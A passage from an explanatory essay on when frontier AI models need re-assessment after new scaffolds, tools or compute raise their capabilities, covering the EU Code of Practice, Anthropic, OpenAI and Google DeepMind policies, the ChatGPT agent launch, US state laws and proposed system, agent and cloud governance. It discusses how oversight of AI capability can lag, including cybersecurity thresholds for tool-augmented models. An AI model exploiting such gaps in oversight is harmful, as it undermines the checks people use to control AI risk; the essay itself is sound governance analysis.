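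Before release, each provider sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if it has other reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities from further training, additional tools or more inference compute, a change in how systems incorporate the model, and a serious incident. If the provider plans to release the change, it must complete the new assessment first. In other cases, it must complete the assessment within a "reasonable" time.

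Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. The Code is better read as counting a powerful new scaffold as a change, even if an outsider built it, because it lists tools and computing power among affordances and treats a change in the model's integrations as a separate reason for an update. But a provider might argue that an outsider's scaffold doesn't change the model at all, and the text doesn't rule that out.

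### What the developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that evaluations typically took place before deployment, during training and after deployment. The first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set numerical triggers for testing. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in training methods. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI (2023) set a trigger at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

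Anthropic's three-month rule was the most useful of these for headroom, because a better scaffold doesn't change the compute used in training. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* extended the interval to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also called for informal forecasts of how much elicitation might raise the results before the next round of tests.

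Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It publishes additional analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. A new scaffold for an old model doesn't trigger this additional analysis. The information in a Risk Report can be up to 30 days old at publication, so if a scaffold appears just after the cut-off date, Anthropic might not publish an analysis of it for about seven months. The policy also sets no age limit on the test results in a report, so a new report might not include new tests.

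GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports assess overall risk, unlike system cards. But Anthropic has weakened its commitment to act on a bad result. Its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did, while the current one presents many of the safeguards for doing so as recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. For headroom, the new policy does more to require regular public analysis than to guarantee that Anthropic will respond to it.

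In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to testing with the best scaffolds available at the time and treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The framework covers new agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier. It also covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment, such as enabling fine-tuning, adding major features or releasing the weights, if they make the earlier reports inapplicable. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and a committee of its leaders can then request a "deep dive" with experts or outside evaluators.

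All of those changes are OpenAI's own. For techniques that other people develop, OpenAI promises to monitor the field and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but sets no deadline. This matters because better tools alone could push a model past some of OpenAI's thresholds. The highest cybersecurity level, Critical, refers to what a "tool-augmented model" can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level, saying it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

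That decision followed further tests of a model that OpenAI had earlier said might be Critical. In this example, a developer reassessed a model as evidence accumulated, though before release. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document also published for legal compliance, says that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment and draws on post-release monitoring. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI will reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

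In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its numerical intervals with regular testing and alert thresholds. An alert threshold is a score at which a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next evaluation. Tying this safety margin to the testing schedule is sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether the margin is wide enough without knowing the interval between tests. Google DeepMind also aims to test the model with scaffolding like that of the systems people are likely to build with it.

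### Was ChatGPT agent a re-assessment?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it assessed a new model and product together. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as a new agentic model in the same family as o3, and the product combined a web browser, a command line and access to users' files. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The higher classification could have come from the new model or the tools, so the case does not show that adding tools to a model led to a higher classification.

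OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed the High threshold, but classified the launch as High as a precaution because earlier models were already close and a series of small improvements could add up. SecureBio, an outside testing group, found that ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't benefit much from retrieving and analysing several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that did. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

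This pattern suggests that better retrieval mattered. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model, and ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate. On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, even with browsing. Its hacking results were similar to o3's and stayed below the High threshold.

During some of SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent changed without warning. It stopped making long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step, and its scores on those questions fell below o3's. A comparison of results from before and after that change would have reflected the product's settings as well as the model's ability.

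### Dividing responsibility between developers and builders

A model's developer and the builder of a scaffold each need information from the other to judge whether the scaffold has made the release assessment out of date. The developer knows how it trained the model and what the assessment assumed, and it can test a version that rarely refuses requests. But it sees only part of each system that others build, and may see nothing if the system runs on downloaded weights. The builder knows its own tools and how often they succeed, but usually can't test that version or see the developer's full results.

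The AI Act distinguishes between model providers, downstream providers and modifiers. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. If the model is among the most advanced, its provider must evaluate it and manage its systemic risks. A downstream provider builds an AI system that incorporates a model. Its duties depend mainly on the system's use and are heaviest for uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A modifier changes the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, and may become the provider of the modified model.

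The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A scaffold uses no training compute, so adding one doesn't normally create those duties. Even training a model to use tools would usually fall far below the limit. Toolformer's extra training used less than 1/300 of the compute needed to reach it, yet produced large gains on some tests. A compute limit is therefore a poor way to identify the builders who increase a model's capabilities most.

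A builder could still have duties as the provider of a system, but a hacking agent sold to security companies probably wouldn't count as high-risk merely because it was good at hacking. The Code encourages model providers to cooperate with builders and to make it easy for them to report serious incidents. But it binds only the model providers who sign it, so a builder that discovers a large capability gain has no duty under the Code to tell anyone.

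The American state laws also focus on model developers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest must also publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and review the framework every year. It is unclear whether a new tool from the developer would count as a substantial modification, and a scaffold from someone else almost certainly wouldn't.

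New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also place their duties on large frontier developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law will require annual independent audits of these developers from 2028. An auditor might notice that a developer's assessment is outdated, but a company that only adds a scaffold to someone else's model would have no duties as a frontier developer under either law.

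One reasonable division of work would have the model's developer record the assumptions, run the re-tests and decide on safeguards. The developer could publish its score on a few harmless benchmarks, with the scaffold and budget it used. A builder whose system beat that score by a set margin would have to tell the developer and test the system for dangerous capabilities. The many builders who don't advance the frontier would have neither duty. These benchmarks would miss a system that was exceptional only at a dangerous task, so security and biology companies would need benchmarks relevant to their fields.

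Independent evaluators are also necessary because a developer that finds a large gain may have to pay for stronger safeguards or withdraw a product. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review.

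The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares recent proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, which differ on how much power an evaluator should have. Anthropic proposes a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a deployment. The power to reverse a deployment is particularly relevant to headroom, because a model could pass before release and fail a year later with better tools.

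### Controls beyond the model

Goemans and colleagues propose four further kinds of governance. Under system governance, a company whose scaffold or tools make a model significantly more capable would take some responsibility for the risk by running evaluations and adding safeguards, much as model developers do now. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. The main difficulty is identifying the few companies whose additions matter this much among very many builders.

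Entity governance applies to the whole organisation. A company might require its staff to review any new scaffold, or any product that lets a model reason for much longer, for misuse before release. Stricter versions require the company to register or obtain a licence to operate. An advantage of this approach is that one team can consider a tool, a scaffold and longer reasoning together. But such rules can become a formality or protect established companies from competitors, and they do little about open-weight models.

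Agent governance limits what an agent may do and makes the agent easier to trace. An agent might have restricted access to other systems, a unique ID and a standard way of communicating with other agents. Goemans and colleagues also call for tests of groups of agents, because several agents may fail or cooperate in ways that a test of one model can't reveal. Criminals who run their own agents could leave out the ID, so these measures probably work best where other systems block agents without one.

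Under cloud governance, companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities, scan a targeted share of activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing use. Goemans and colleagues think a combination is most promising. For example, a suspicious result from an automated content check together with a sudden rise in computing use could justify inspecting specific records, unless the customer had a verified legitimate purpose.

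They acknowledge serious legal, commercial and technical obstacles, especially around privacy, and doubt that misuse will always take enough computing to stand out. AISI's results support that doubt, since even a long attack on its simulated corporate network cost less than $100. Ordinary coding agents also use millions of tokens, so monitoring computing patterns seems more likely to detect a large campaign than a single attack.

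Critics object that these proposals may be premature, because they would spread limited resources across many weak measures and create an inefficient patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues reply that they don't expect every proposal to be workable now, but that governments and companies should start preparing because they could have nothing ready if they wait until model-level controls have clearly failed. This is a good argument for research and small trials, but it doesn't show that any particular control is worth the resources it would take.

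Goemans and colleagues argue that cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only frontier models reach the highest level. This is their reply to the objection that the base model still sets the limit. The evidence on token budgets fits their reply better than the evidence on general-purpose scaffolds does.

### After the weights are public

Under the Code, a provider facing unacceptable risks should restrict, withdraw or recall its model as necessary. Once the weights are public, these measures can affect only future downloads and the provider's own service. The decision to publish the weights is therefore the last trigger for reassessment while the provider can still prevent access. OpenAI's framework treats that decision as a reason for a new assessment whose tests include fine-tuning.

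The Code also suggests staging access. While the model is available only through an interface, the developer can run the lighter re-test each month. If the scores are still rising, the developer can delay publishing the weights or keep them private.

Re-tests remain useful after a model's weights are published, and anyone with the hardware can run them without the developer's permission. A large gain would give other developers reason to re-test similar models and reconsider plans to publish new weights. It could also invalidate other assessments, because the Code lets providers skip some work on a model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". If the earlier model loses that status, providers that relied on it have six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work they skipped.

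Hosting companies can stop distributing a dangerous version, and cloud companies can refuse to run it for unverified customers, although existing copies will remain in use elsewhere. If a re-test shows that a public model can now find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can also make the model less useful to attackers by running the same system on their own code and fixing what it finds.

In biology, Goemans and colleagues point to checks on companies that make DNA to order. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen their orders. Such checks can work whichever model or scaffold a customer used to design the order, but they may take months or years to set up. A developer considering an open release should therefore find out which of these defences already exist, because it can't rely on withdrawing the model while others build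 them.
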